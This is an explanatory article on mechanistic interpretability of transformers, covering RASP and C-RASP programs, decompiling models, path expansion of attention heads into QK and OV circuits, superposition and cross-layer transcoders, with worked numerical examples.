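With a programming language for transformers, theorists can prove which problems a transformer could solve. Much recent work uses C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024. A C-RASP program counts the positions so far that meet some condition and compares the counts. For example, to check whether brackets of one type are balanced, it can count the opening and closing brackets up to each position, mark any position where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and accept the input if no position is marked and the final counts are equal. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) explains that no C-RASP program can check whether a text contains "aa", because the language can't refer to the position just before the current one.

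Real transformers may still be able to find "aa". C-RASP corresponds to models without position information, and a head with position vectors can learn to attend one step back.

Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that fixed-precision transformers can express exactly what a restricted language called C-RASP₊ can. This language has the same power as a temporal logic that can only express whether something was true at some earlier point. Such a transformer can't check brackets nested to any depth, since that requires counting without limit. However, anyone who fixes a maximum input length can convert a C-RASP program into a C-RASP₊ program that works up to that length, and the new program's size grows only polynomially with the length. The limitation therefore matters less than it first seems for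 models with a limited context.

Two formal languages can be equally expressive but need descriptions of very different lengths. The temporal logic needs a formula 1,000 levels deep to describe a run of 1,000 a's, and C-RASP₊ can be exponentially more compact. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that every fixed-precision transformer has an equivalent C-RASP₊ program, but the bound on the program's size grows exponentially with the model's width. For a width of 4,096, even $2^{4096}$ has more than 1,200 digits. Nobody could read a program of that size, so the theorem guarantees that an exact description exists, but not that it is useful as an explanation.

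Whether transformers learn a task is a separate question from whether they can express it. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) used a restricted version of RASP to test the idea that models learn a task well when a short program for it exists. If so, a model trained on short inputs should also succeed on longer ones, which researchers call length generalisation. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a later, formal version of the conjecture, that C-RASP captures precisely the languages on which transformers can generalise to longer inputs. Experiments support a close link, but they also show that being expressible is not enough. A related language, B-RASP, can express the "flip-flop" task, which is to recall the last bit written to a memory, but transformers don't learn it efficiently.

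The same report mentions a limit on proofs about particular models. A computer can in principle always decide whether a neural network with a fixed number of inputs meets a specification, although this may take a very long time. No general procedure exists for transformers, which accept inputs of any length, so knowing all the weights doesn't guarantee an answer to every question about behaviour.

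### Do trained models run these programs?

Phuong and Hutter's 50 lines of pseudocode describe a transformer with random weights as accurately as a trained one. A RASP program is a more specific claim about how a particular model computes its answers. That claim can be wrong even when the model gets every answer right, because the model may use a different algorithm.

Weiss and colleagues found cases of this. In a model trained to reverse sequences, the second layer's head matched `flip` perfectly. The first layer's head favoured the last position instead of spreading its weight evenly, so it seems to have found the length in another way, possibly from the index of the last position. For sorting, their program uses two layers, but one-layer models averaged 99.0% accuracy, and 99.9% with twice as many heads. These models seem to have counted how often each possible token occurred, which is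 enough to produce the sorted list when there are few possible tokens. Weiss and colleagues also trained models on three of the harder tasks with an extra reward for copying the program's attention patterns. Those models scored above 99% with patterns like the program's. Transformers can therefore learn such programs, but training on the task alone may lead them to compute the answer differently.

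Lindner and colleagues compiled a sorting program into a transformer, then compressed the model into a smaller residual stream and found that it no longer followed the program exactly. They trained only the projection between the two streams, penalising differences from the original layer outputs. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average similarity of its layer outputs to the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. It apparently stored each token's target position as a single number, while the original model used a separate dimension for each possible position.

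Balanced brackets are a harder test of the program view because there is an obvious program to expect. To predict a closing bracket, a model must identify the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. Programmers usually solve this with a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when the matching closing bracket appears. Earlier researchers had seen attention heads that focused on the last open bracket, as a stack would suggest. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained small two-layer models on two types of brackets nested up to four deep. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack.

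The attention patterns also varied a great deal between training runs. Wen and colleagues trained each design from 40 random starting points and compared the patterns on the same input. The average squared difference was 2.20 with position vectors and 2.27 without, against 2.85 for random patterns. The difference fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer to pass on only each bracket's type and depth.

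Wen and colleagues also proved why so many attention patterns work. Under some technical conditions, a model with such a first layer can be right at every length only if each matched pair of brackets cancels out in the second layer's sum. Otherwise, one could insert the same pair thousands of times until what remained in the sum outweighed the open bracket that matters. Many attention patterns allow this cancellation, including one that gives every position equal attention, and models restricted to that pattern reached over 99% accuracy. They also proved that two transformers that compute different functions can share a given weight matrix, so one can't tell them apart by inspecting that matrix alone.

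These results show that a correct program for the task, together with high accuracy, is poor evidence about what a model does inside. They don't show that every model found a different algorithm, since different patterns can achieve the same cancellation. The models did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, so they hadn't learned a fully general method. Adding a training penalty for pairs that fail to cancel improved performance on these longer sequences.

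A more direct approach is to extract a program from the trained model. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) do this for small GPT-2-style models in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They first rewrite the model in a version of RASP that keeps the softmax. This is exact if the normalisation steps behave like fixed linear maps, but it requires a variable for every route through the model. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the program has 16,201,616 lines. They then remove whatever has little effect on the output and try to replace the learned matrices with simple operations such as "same token". This leaves three lines, which average the tokens into a histogram and use it as the logits.

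Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Models generalised to the longer inputs on eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages. The researchers extracted programs for all eight of these tasks and nine of these languages. Extraction failed for all six of the tasks and languages on which no model generalised.

One extracted program checks brackets of a single type nested up to four deep. Its attention is uniform, much as Wen and colleagues' theorem allows, and would look meaningless on a heatmap, but the program shows that it averages over all positions to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The marker occurs once, so its share supplies the scale, as the first position did in the reversal program. The next step uses these shares to allow an opening bracket while fewer than four are open,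 a closing bracket while at least one is open, and the end of the text when none are. For nesting limits of 2 and 12, the models had learned more complicated variants with unequal attention weights.

The evidence has gaps. Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program matches all of the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs, so the two may disagree on up to one input in ten. They take a failed extraction as a sign that the model has no short program to find, but the method also failed on five languages where models did generalise, so a failure may reflect the method's limits, as they acknowledge. The models had at most four layers, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a language model. They doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, because its training text is so varied, though it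 might contain short programs for particular tasks.

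## The case for deriving circuits from the weights

Huang and colleagues begin by rewriting a trained model exactly, with one variable for every route from input to output. They can do this without guessing what the model has learned. Elhage and colleagues worked out a rewriting of this kind in 2021, and compared their aim to that of a programmer who recovers readable source code from a compiled program. They started from the trained weights, multiplied out the equations and looked for pieces small enough to understand.

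The main advantage of deriving circuits from the weights is that a product of weight matrices shows what a head would do with any pair of tokens, including pairs that nobody thought to test, while an attention heatmap shows only what the head did on one text. However, the method works cleanly only on simple models. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. Most of these had 12 heads of size 64 in each layer, for a width of 768, and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They acknowledge that little of the mathematics was new, and their contribution was to use it to interpret trained models.

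### One head as two matrices

To see why stacking the heads' averaged value vectors $r^1, \dots, r^H$ gives the same result as adding the heads' outputs, cut the large matrix that multiplies the stack into one block per head:

$$\begin{pmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{pmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \cdots$$

We can therefore take one head at a time. Its output at position $i$ is $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$. Multiplying by $W_O$ before or after the sum gives the same result, so

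$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

Elhage and colleagues write this as $h(x) = (A \otimes W_{OV})\,x$. The symbol $\otimes$ is a tensor product. Here it means that $A$ mixes the positions while $W_{OV}$ acts on the vector at each position, and the order of the two operations doesn't matter. The toy head from the first section has

$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

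Averaging the three stream vectors first, with weights 0.620, 0.074 and 0.306, gives $(0.926, 0.380)$. Multiplying this average by $W_{OV}$ gives $(0.380, -0.926)$, the same output as before. The scores simplify in the same way, since $q_i^\top k_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$. The QK circuit therefore determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit what it writes.

As we saw earlier, only the product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affects the scores. Similarly, $W_O$ and $W_V$ affect the output only through $W_{OV}$. If we replace $W_O$ with $W_O S$ and $W_V$ with $S^{-1} W_V$, where $S$ is any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix, the two changes cancel in $W_{OV}$, as *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) explains. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, lists a similar freedom for queries and keys. Replacing $W_Q$ with $S^\top W_Q$ and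 $W_K$ with $S^{-1} W_K$ leaves $W_{QK}$ unchanged. In a head of size 64, each $S$ has 4,096 entries, and any choice of entries that keeps $S$ invertible leaves every prediction the same. A researcher who studied, say, the third entry of a head's value vectors would be studying something that depends on which of these equivalent sets of weights training happened to produce.

Rotary positions, which most current models use, limit this argument. García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, write the score in such a model as $x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j$, where the rotation $R_{j-i}$ depends on the distance between the two tokens, so the head has a different QK matrix for each distance. The matrix $S$ must also leave these rotations unchanged. *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that the only rotations one can still apply turn pairs of entries separately, so a head of size 128 has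 64 free angles. Rotary positions do not change the argument for $W_{OV}$.

### From no layers to one

The model with no layers, $W_U W_E$, can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning how likely each token is to follow the current one. Elhage and colleagues point out that the same product occurs in every larger transformer, because the residual stream also carries the embedding unchanged to the final layer's output. In a larger model, this product seems to cover the pairs that more general rules miss, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". They add that we shouldn't expect $W_U$ to undo $W_E$, although it is called the unembedding, because that would predict the current token again.

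Now add one attention layer. Let $t$ stand for the input tokens, each written as a column with a single 1. The model embeds them, adds the output of each head and unembeds the result:

$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U) \Big( \text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h \Big) (\text{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

$\text{Id}$ is the identity, which leaves its input alone. Each factor in this product is a layer. Multiplying out the brackets turns it into a sum in which each term is a complete route from tokens to logits:

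$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \big( W_U W_{OV}^h W_E \big)$$

This is path expansion. The first term is the direct path, and the others are the routes through each head. The toy model has one head and three tokens, so the whole expansion fits in a small table. These are the contributions to the three logits at position 3:

| Route | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
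| Direct path | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Head, from position 1 (weight 0.620) | 0 | −0.620 | −0.620 |
| Head, from position 2 (weight 0.074) | 0.074 | 0 | 0.074 |
| Head, from position 3 (weight 0.306) | 0.306 | −0.306 | 0 |
| Total | 1.380 | 0.074 | 1.454 |

The totals equal the logits from the forward pass. The table also shows how the head roughly doubles the first token's probability. Attending to the first token, which gets most of the head's weight, lowers the other two tokens' logits and adds nothing to the first token's own. The small rise in the first token's logit comes from the other two positions. So although the attention weights and the change in probability suggest that the head copies the first token, it doesn't.

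The expansion isn't quite linear in the tokens, because the attention patterns $A^h$ also depend on them. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining two runs of the model. In the first, they record every attention pattern. In the second, they force the heads to use the recorded patterns, whatever the input. With the patterns frozen, each logit is a weighted sum over the tokens, and all the nonlinearity is in the step that produced the patterns. The frozen model matches the real one only on the recorded text, because replacing a token would normally change the patterns too.

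### Reading skip-trigrams

Each head now comes down to two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{QK table: } W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E, \qquad \text{OV table: } W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$$

The QK table contains the attention score between every present token and every earlier token. The OV table contains the effect of each earlier token on every next-token logit when the head gives that token its full attention. For a given earlier token A, the QK table shows which present tokens B attend strongly to A, and the OV table shows which next tokens C then become more likely. Together they give a skip-trigram, "A ... B, so C".

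Elhage and colleagues searched the tables of trained one-layer models for large entries. One skip-trigram was "Israel ... K, so nes", which begins to spell "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Others depend on the tokenizer. The name " Ralph" is a single token when a space comes before it, but at the start of a paragraph it is split into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and make "alph" more likely. A few heads in each model respond mainly to position, for instance by attending to the current token or the one before it.

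Copying was by far the most common behaviour. A typical head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to, and it attends only from places where that token could plausibly come next. This is a crude way of learning from context. After a rare name occurs once, for example, the model is more likely to predict it again.

The tables are harder to read than this suggests. A score in the QK table is meaningful only relative to the other scores for the same present token, because adding a constant to all of them leaves the softmax unchanged. A near-zero entry may only mean that another head already performs that function. The attention weight on A also depends on every other earlier token in the text, because the softmax normalizes over all of them together.

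*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) gives some evidence that circuits can also be read from the weights outside attention-only models. Its one-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, had a bilinear MLP, which multiplies two linear functions of the residual stream together instead of applying a function such as the GELU. The interactions between pairs of tokens can therefore be calculated from the weights alone. Among skip-trigrams that end in a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 with the largest weights in one head paired a verb such as "say", "shout" or "whisper" with a comma or a colon, which is a sensible rule for where speech begins.

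### "Keep ... in bay"

The best argument for reading weights may be a mistake that it explains. Suppose one head learns both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". The present tokens "in" and "at" must both attend to "keep", and the OV table must raise both "mind" and "bay" when the head attends to "keep". Say that "in" gives "keep" a weight of 0.5, that "at" gives it 0.4, and that full attention to "keep" would add 3 to the logit of "mind" and 2 to that of "bay". The head then adds the following:

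| Text so far | Weight on "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep ... in | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| keep ... at | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The head raises "mind" one and a half times as much as "bay" in both rows, so it can't distinguish the two phrases. Any choice of positive numbers would also raise "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Elhage and colleagues attribute this to the head's factored form. An unrestricted table of three-token rules would be a function $f(a, b, c)$, but a head can only represent something like $f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c)$. The present token $b$ affects how much the head writes but not what it writes, which depends only on the earlier token $a$.

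The rest of the model can partly hide the problem. The direct path could make "bay" less likely after every "in", or a second head could handle "at bay" separately. Elhage and colleagues think that the shared head probably helps the model overall, despite the errors. They often saw errors of this kind in the tables but didn't measure how much they reduced accuracy. Still, someone who only saw the model's outputs would have trouble explaining why "keep in bay" becomes more likely, while the reason is obvious from the two tables.

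### A test for copying

With 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so finding interesting ones by hand doesn't summarise a head. For copying, Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector that $M$ only rescales, $Mv = \lambda v$, and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If $M$ is an OV table and $\lambda$ is positive, then $v$ is a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. It might represent all plural words, or one word with different capitalisation. A statistic between −1 and 1 summarises the whole table:

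$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

A random table should score near 0, because its positive and negative eigenvalues balance. The toy head scores exactly 0. A head with only positive real eigenvalues scores 1. The calculation takes little compute because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so one can use a 64 × 64 matrix instead of a 50,000 × 50,000 one.

By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, which agreed with what Elhage and colleagues had seen in the tables. They warn that the statistic isn't proof. A matrix can have all positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits. A small example is

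$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 3, so it gets a perfect score of 1. But attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 4. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal entries, so a good score shows that tokens raise their own logits on average. This matrix passes because attending to the second token raises that token's own logit by 5.

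Elhage and colleagues also examined the diagonal directly and measured how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. The results agreed, but they didn't consider any of these measures a fully reliable definition of copying. In some cases it is unclear what counts as copying. In somewhat larger models, they found heads that carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words without copying a token.

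Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, applied the copying score to models small enough to check by eye. The vocabulary has six names and two markers, so each table is 8 × 8. Given "John Mary John", the model must answer with the name that occurs once. A one-layer model with one head fails. Its OV table shows clean copying, but the final position attends about equally to both names, and each gets a probability of about 0.5. With two heads the model is always right, although Adhikari notes that skip-trigrams alone can't express the task. The first head has the eigenvalues of a copying head. The second head has mixed eigenvalues, and its output lies closest to the correct name's direction minus the wrong name's. The two heads' contributions to the wrong name roughly cancel. The copying score correctly describes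 the first head, but it doesn't explain why the model succeeds.

### Whether one-layer models are "fully understood"

Elhage and colleagues ask whether their results amount to understanding the model, and they answer with a qualified yes. They say "There's no longer any algorithmic mystery", and they understand the model as one might understand a huge linear regression or a large database. Every number in the tables concerns tokens that a person can read, and anyone can look up what the model would do with a given pair of tokens. But the result is what they call "a giant pile of cards", and nobody could hold it all in mind.

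Path expansion gives the parameters a meaning but makes the description much longer. A one-layer model of the usual size has about 79 million parameters. In the expanded form, the direct path and the two tables for each of the 12 heads have about 62.5 billion entries, roughly 800 times as many. Shortening the description again requires summaries such as the copying score, which are no longer exact.

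### Two layers and three kinds of composition

A second layer reads a residual stream that already contains the first layer's output. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the sets of heads in the two layers. The model is again a product with one factor per layer, and multiplying it out gives

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+ \sum_{h \in H_1 \cup H_2} A^h \otimes \big( W_U W_{OV}^h W_E \big) \;+ \sum_{h_1 \in H_1} \sum_{h_2 \in H_2} \big( A^{h_2} A^{h_1} \big) \otimes \big( W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E \big)$$

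The direct path and the single-head terms look the same as before. The last group is new and covers information that one head moves and a later head moves again. Elhage and colleagues call each such pair a virtual attention head because it acts like one extra head. Multiplying the two heads' attention patterns shows where it attends, and multiplying their OV matrices shows what it writes. For example, if two heads each attend to the previous token, their virtual head attends two tokens back.

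This equation hides the biggest difference from a one-layer model, which lies inside the patterns $A^{h_2}$. A second-layer head computes its scores from the updated stream. Write $x_i$ for the embedding at position $i$ and $o_i$ for what the first layer adds there. The score is then

$$(x_i + o_i)^\top W_{QK} (x_j + o_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + o_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + x_i^\top W_{QK}\, o_j + o_i^\top W_{QK}\, o_j$$

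The first term is the score that a one-layer model would compute. The others depend on the first layer. This gives three ways for an earlier head to affect a later one:

- **Q-composition:** the later head's query reads what the earlier head wrote, as in the term $o_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$.
- **K-composition:** the later head's key reads it, as in $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, o_j$. The last term combines both.
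- **V-composition:** the later head's value reads it, which produces the virtual heads above.

Q- and K-composition change where a head attends, and V-composition changes what information it moves. In a simple example of K-composition, a first-layer head always attends to the previous token. It writes $o_j = W_{OV}\, x_{j-1}$ at position $j$, so the third term becomes $x_i^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}\, x_{j-1}$. The second-layer head can now score position $j$ by the token before it, which no combination of skip-trigrams can do. Induction heads depend on this ability, and a later section covers them in large models.

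To see which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the relevant matrices and compared the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. For K-composition the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value near zero means that the later head ignores the directions in which the earlier one writes. In the two-layer model that they studied most closely, the clearest case was K-composition between one previous-token head and several second-layer heads, though they later corrected the diagram that showed this.

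Many small virtual heads could still matter in total, so they also removed all the virtual heads at once. Because a virtual head exists only in the expanded equation and can't be deleted like a component, they froze the attention patterns and ran the model repeatedly. In the first run they kept every head's output out of the stream, which left only the direct path, and saved what each head would have written. In the next run they inserted the saved outputs, which added every single-head term but no chains of heads. Adding the chains of two in another run improved the predictions only slightly, so one can ignore V-composition in this model. The test did not measure Q- and K-composition, because the attention patterns were fixed throughout.

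The result may not extend to deeper models. With 12 heads per layer, the two-layer expansion has 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms. An attention-only model with GPT-3's 96 layers of 96 heads would have $97^{96}$ terms, a number with 191 digits. Elhage and colleagues suspect that virtual heads matter more in large models, because there are many more of them and because small tasks, such as noticing the tense of a passage, don't need a whole head.

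### What the expansion leaves out

The largest omission is the MLP layers, which contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Path expansion works for attention layers because a head with a frozen pattern is linear, but it doesn't work for MLP layers because the GELU is nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues call this a major weakness of their work. They expect to be able to explain well under the remaining third of a real model, since many heads read from MLP layers or write to them.

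Omitting biases, the constant vectors in the equations, matters little. The weight matrices can represent them if the stream has an extra dimension whose entry is always 1.

Normalisation is only partly linear. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the learned vector $g$ are both linear, so they can be folded into nearby matrices. Dividing by $s$ cannot, because $s$ depends on the whole stream. For any one input, the division scales every route through that step by the same factor, so those routes keep their relative sizes, but routes through different layers become harder to compare.

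When Loftus and colleagues split each logit, they hold the last normalisation at its scale for the given input, but removing a component changes that scale. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested how much this matters for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 texts. They measured a head's true direct effect by subtracting its output from the final stream and normalising again. The fixed-scale estimate, which researchers often use to decide which heads matter, was off by 49% of the average effect.

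Baroni and colleagues then removed all normalisation from GPT-2. They replaced one normalisation step at a time with a fixed linear map and trained the model a little further after each replacement. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by 0.03 to 0.10 on a filtered test set, and the error in the estimate fell to zero. However, the largest model failed badly on a few unusual texts that the filter had removed. The internals of the altered models are similar but not identical to those of the originals, so a finding about an altered model is only a good guess about the original.

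Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, took the opposite approach and extended the expansion to ordinary transformers, including their MLP layers and normalisation. They replace each nonlinear layer with truncated Taylor series, which approximate a function near a point by a polynomial. A model with $L$ blocks then becomes a sum of $2^L$ routes plus a remainder. They used the routes to extract bigram and skip-trigram statistics of existing language models without running them on any text. For a linear network the remainder is zero and the result is the ordinary path expansion. For a real transformer the remainder generally isn't zero, even with longer series, so the method loses the exactness that made the one-layer case attractive. Chen and colleagues found that the remainder can be small in practice, but one has to measure it for each model.

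### Deriving the weights from the training objective

Path expansion takes the trained weights as given. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) ask why training produces those weights, and derive formulas for them from the statistics of the training text. Their model is attention-only, with one head per layer. It gives every token its own dimension, so there is no embedding and every weight matrix is already a token-by-token table. The matrices are $M_U$ (from the stream to the logits), $M_{OV}$ and $M_{QK}$. Training starts with all of them at or near zero and uses the ordinary next-token objective.

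At zero, the model gives every token the same probability. The first training step changes only $M_U$. It raises the logit of token $j$ after token $i$ if $j$ follows $i$ more often than an even split over the vocabulary would predict. With $P(i)$ for the frequency of token $i$ and $V$ for the size of the vocabulary, the change is proportional to

$$B_{ij} = P(i) \Big( P(j \mid i) - \frac{1}{V} \Big)$$

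The other matrices can't move yet, because anything a head writes still has to pass through $M_U$, which was zero. At the second step $M_{OV}$ begins to change. $M_{QK}$ follows at the third, since moving attention makes no difference until heads have something to write. After $s$ steps with a small learning rate $\eta$ (the factor that sets the size of each step), the main terms are

$$M_U \approx s\eta\, B, \qquad M_{OV} \approx \binom{s}{2} \eta^2\, \Phi^\top B^\top, \qquad M_{QK} \approx \Big( 3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3} \Big) \eta^4\, Q$$

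The matrix $\Phi$ records which tokens tend to appear anywhere before a given token in the text. $Q$ combines $B$ and $\Phi$ and measures how well an earlier token predicts what follows the current one. Im and colleagues prove bounds on the error of each approximation, for every layer.

These formulas fit the circuits above. The direct path is a table of bigrams, as in the zero-layer model, except that it gives more weight to frequent tokens. The path through a head has the OV table $\Phi^\top B^\top B$. The product $B^\top B$ links tokens that follow the same words and can therefore stand in for each other. In a collection of children's stories, it linked "happy" with "sad" and "excited", while $\Phi$ linked "fish" with "pond" and "lake". A head that attends to "pond" should raise the logits of "fish" and of words that occur in the same places as "fish". The $Q$ term makes the head attend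 to tokens where doing so improves the prediction.

To test the theory, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on those stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They compared the weights with the formulas by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices are proportional. At a low learning rate, the similarity never fell below 0.998 in 100 passes through the data. At ten times that rate, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. With these settings, the theorem's conditions cover only the first five steps at the low rate, but the agreement lasted through all 100 passes, or about 3,200 steps.

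The model had not learned much by then, however. Its loss had fallen from 8.00, which is blind guessing among 3,000 words, to 5.35, which is about as uncertain as a choice among 210 equally likely words. Im and colleagues also removed the predicted part from one matrix at a time and measured the loss again:

| Predicted part removed from | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.349 |
| $M_{QK}$, by layer | 5.350, 5.352, 5.361 |
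| $M_{OV}$, by layer | 6.192, 6.526, 6.520 |
| $M_U$ | 8.287 |

The formula for the attention weights is the most elaborate of the three, and removing what it predicts hardly changes the model. We would expect this from the theory, because those weights grow most slowly. But the small effect also means that the experiment confirms the form of the attention weights at a stage when they contribute almost nothing to the model's predictions.

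To test a more realistic case, Im and colleagues used saved training checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with MLP layers and many heads per layer. Its weights aren't token-by-token tables, so they compared patterns of correlation between tokens. Early in training, these patterns agreed strongly with the theory in almost every layer. The agreement later weakened, starting in the earlier layers. The researchers examined individual heads in three layers, and those in the middle one specialised fastest. The formulas predict the same matrices for every layer, so they can't explain how heads come to do different jobs.

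## The case for explaining models through learned parts

Path expansion describes a model in terms of its attention heads and leaves out the neurons in the MLP layers. Many interpretability researchers expect that adding the neurons would fail, because they think heads and neurons are the wrong units. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, and several heads can perform one function together. If these researchers are right, an exact account requires finding better parts before working out how they interact.

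### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition (more features than dimensions). Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in tiny networks that compress a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then try to recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature. Suppose the three features are "the text is in French", "a year has just appeared" and "a bracket is open". We can fit them into two dimensions by placing their directions 120 degrees apart, with $b = 0$:

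$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.866 & -0.866 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Active features | $h$ | Before the ReLU | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (0.866, 0.5) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Year | (−0.866, 0.5) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| French and year | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. The feature causes a reading of −0.5 for each of the others, but the ReLU removes this interference. When two features are active, they are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide on 0.7% of inputs, compared with half of all inputs if each is active half the time.

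Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements. When five features were almost always active, a network with two dimensions represented the two most important and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them. Networks without the ReLU never did this. The constant $b$ also helps, because a negative $b$ can cancel positive interference. With five evenly spaced directions, for example, each feature causes a reading of 0.309 for its neighbours.

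If we treat the second entry of $h$ as a neuron, its value is 0.5 for both French text and a year. The texts that activate this neuron would therefore be a mixture of French and dates, although the network represents the two features separately, as different directions in the space. Neither direction lines up with a single neuron.

In these experiments, the researchers chose the features and how often each occurred. No such list exists for a real language model, and the researchers call it "very unclear" how much of what they found carries over to one.

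### Transcoders and the replacement model

One possible solution to superposition is to imitate each MLP layer with a transcoder, a much wider network that has room for one unit per feature. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts the layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer's computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

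Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a cross-layer version at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Let $y^\ell$ be the stream vector that enters the MLP layer of block $\ell$, and $m^\ell$ that layer's output. The transcoder computes feature activations $a^\ell$ and uses them to predict the output:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, y^\ell), \qquad \hat{m}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k$$

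JumpReLU turns every number below a threshold into zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The sum over $k$ means that a feature in block 3 can contribute directly to the predicted MLP outputs of block 3 and all later blocks. Training minimises two terms:

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat{m}^\ell - m^\ell \rVert^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

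The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second is the sparsity penalty. Tanh rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1. If the quantity in brackets is 1, the feature adds $0.76\lambda$ to the loss, and if it is 10, the feature adds about $\lambda$. The penalty therefore roughly counts the active features and does little to weaken the strong ones. The penalty includes the length of the feature's output vectors, $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert$, because otherwise training could avoid it by making the activations tiny and the output vectors huge.

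The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token, and its normalised prediction error was about 11.5%. A transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

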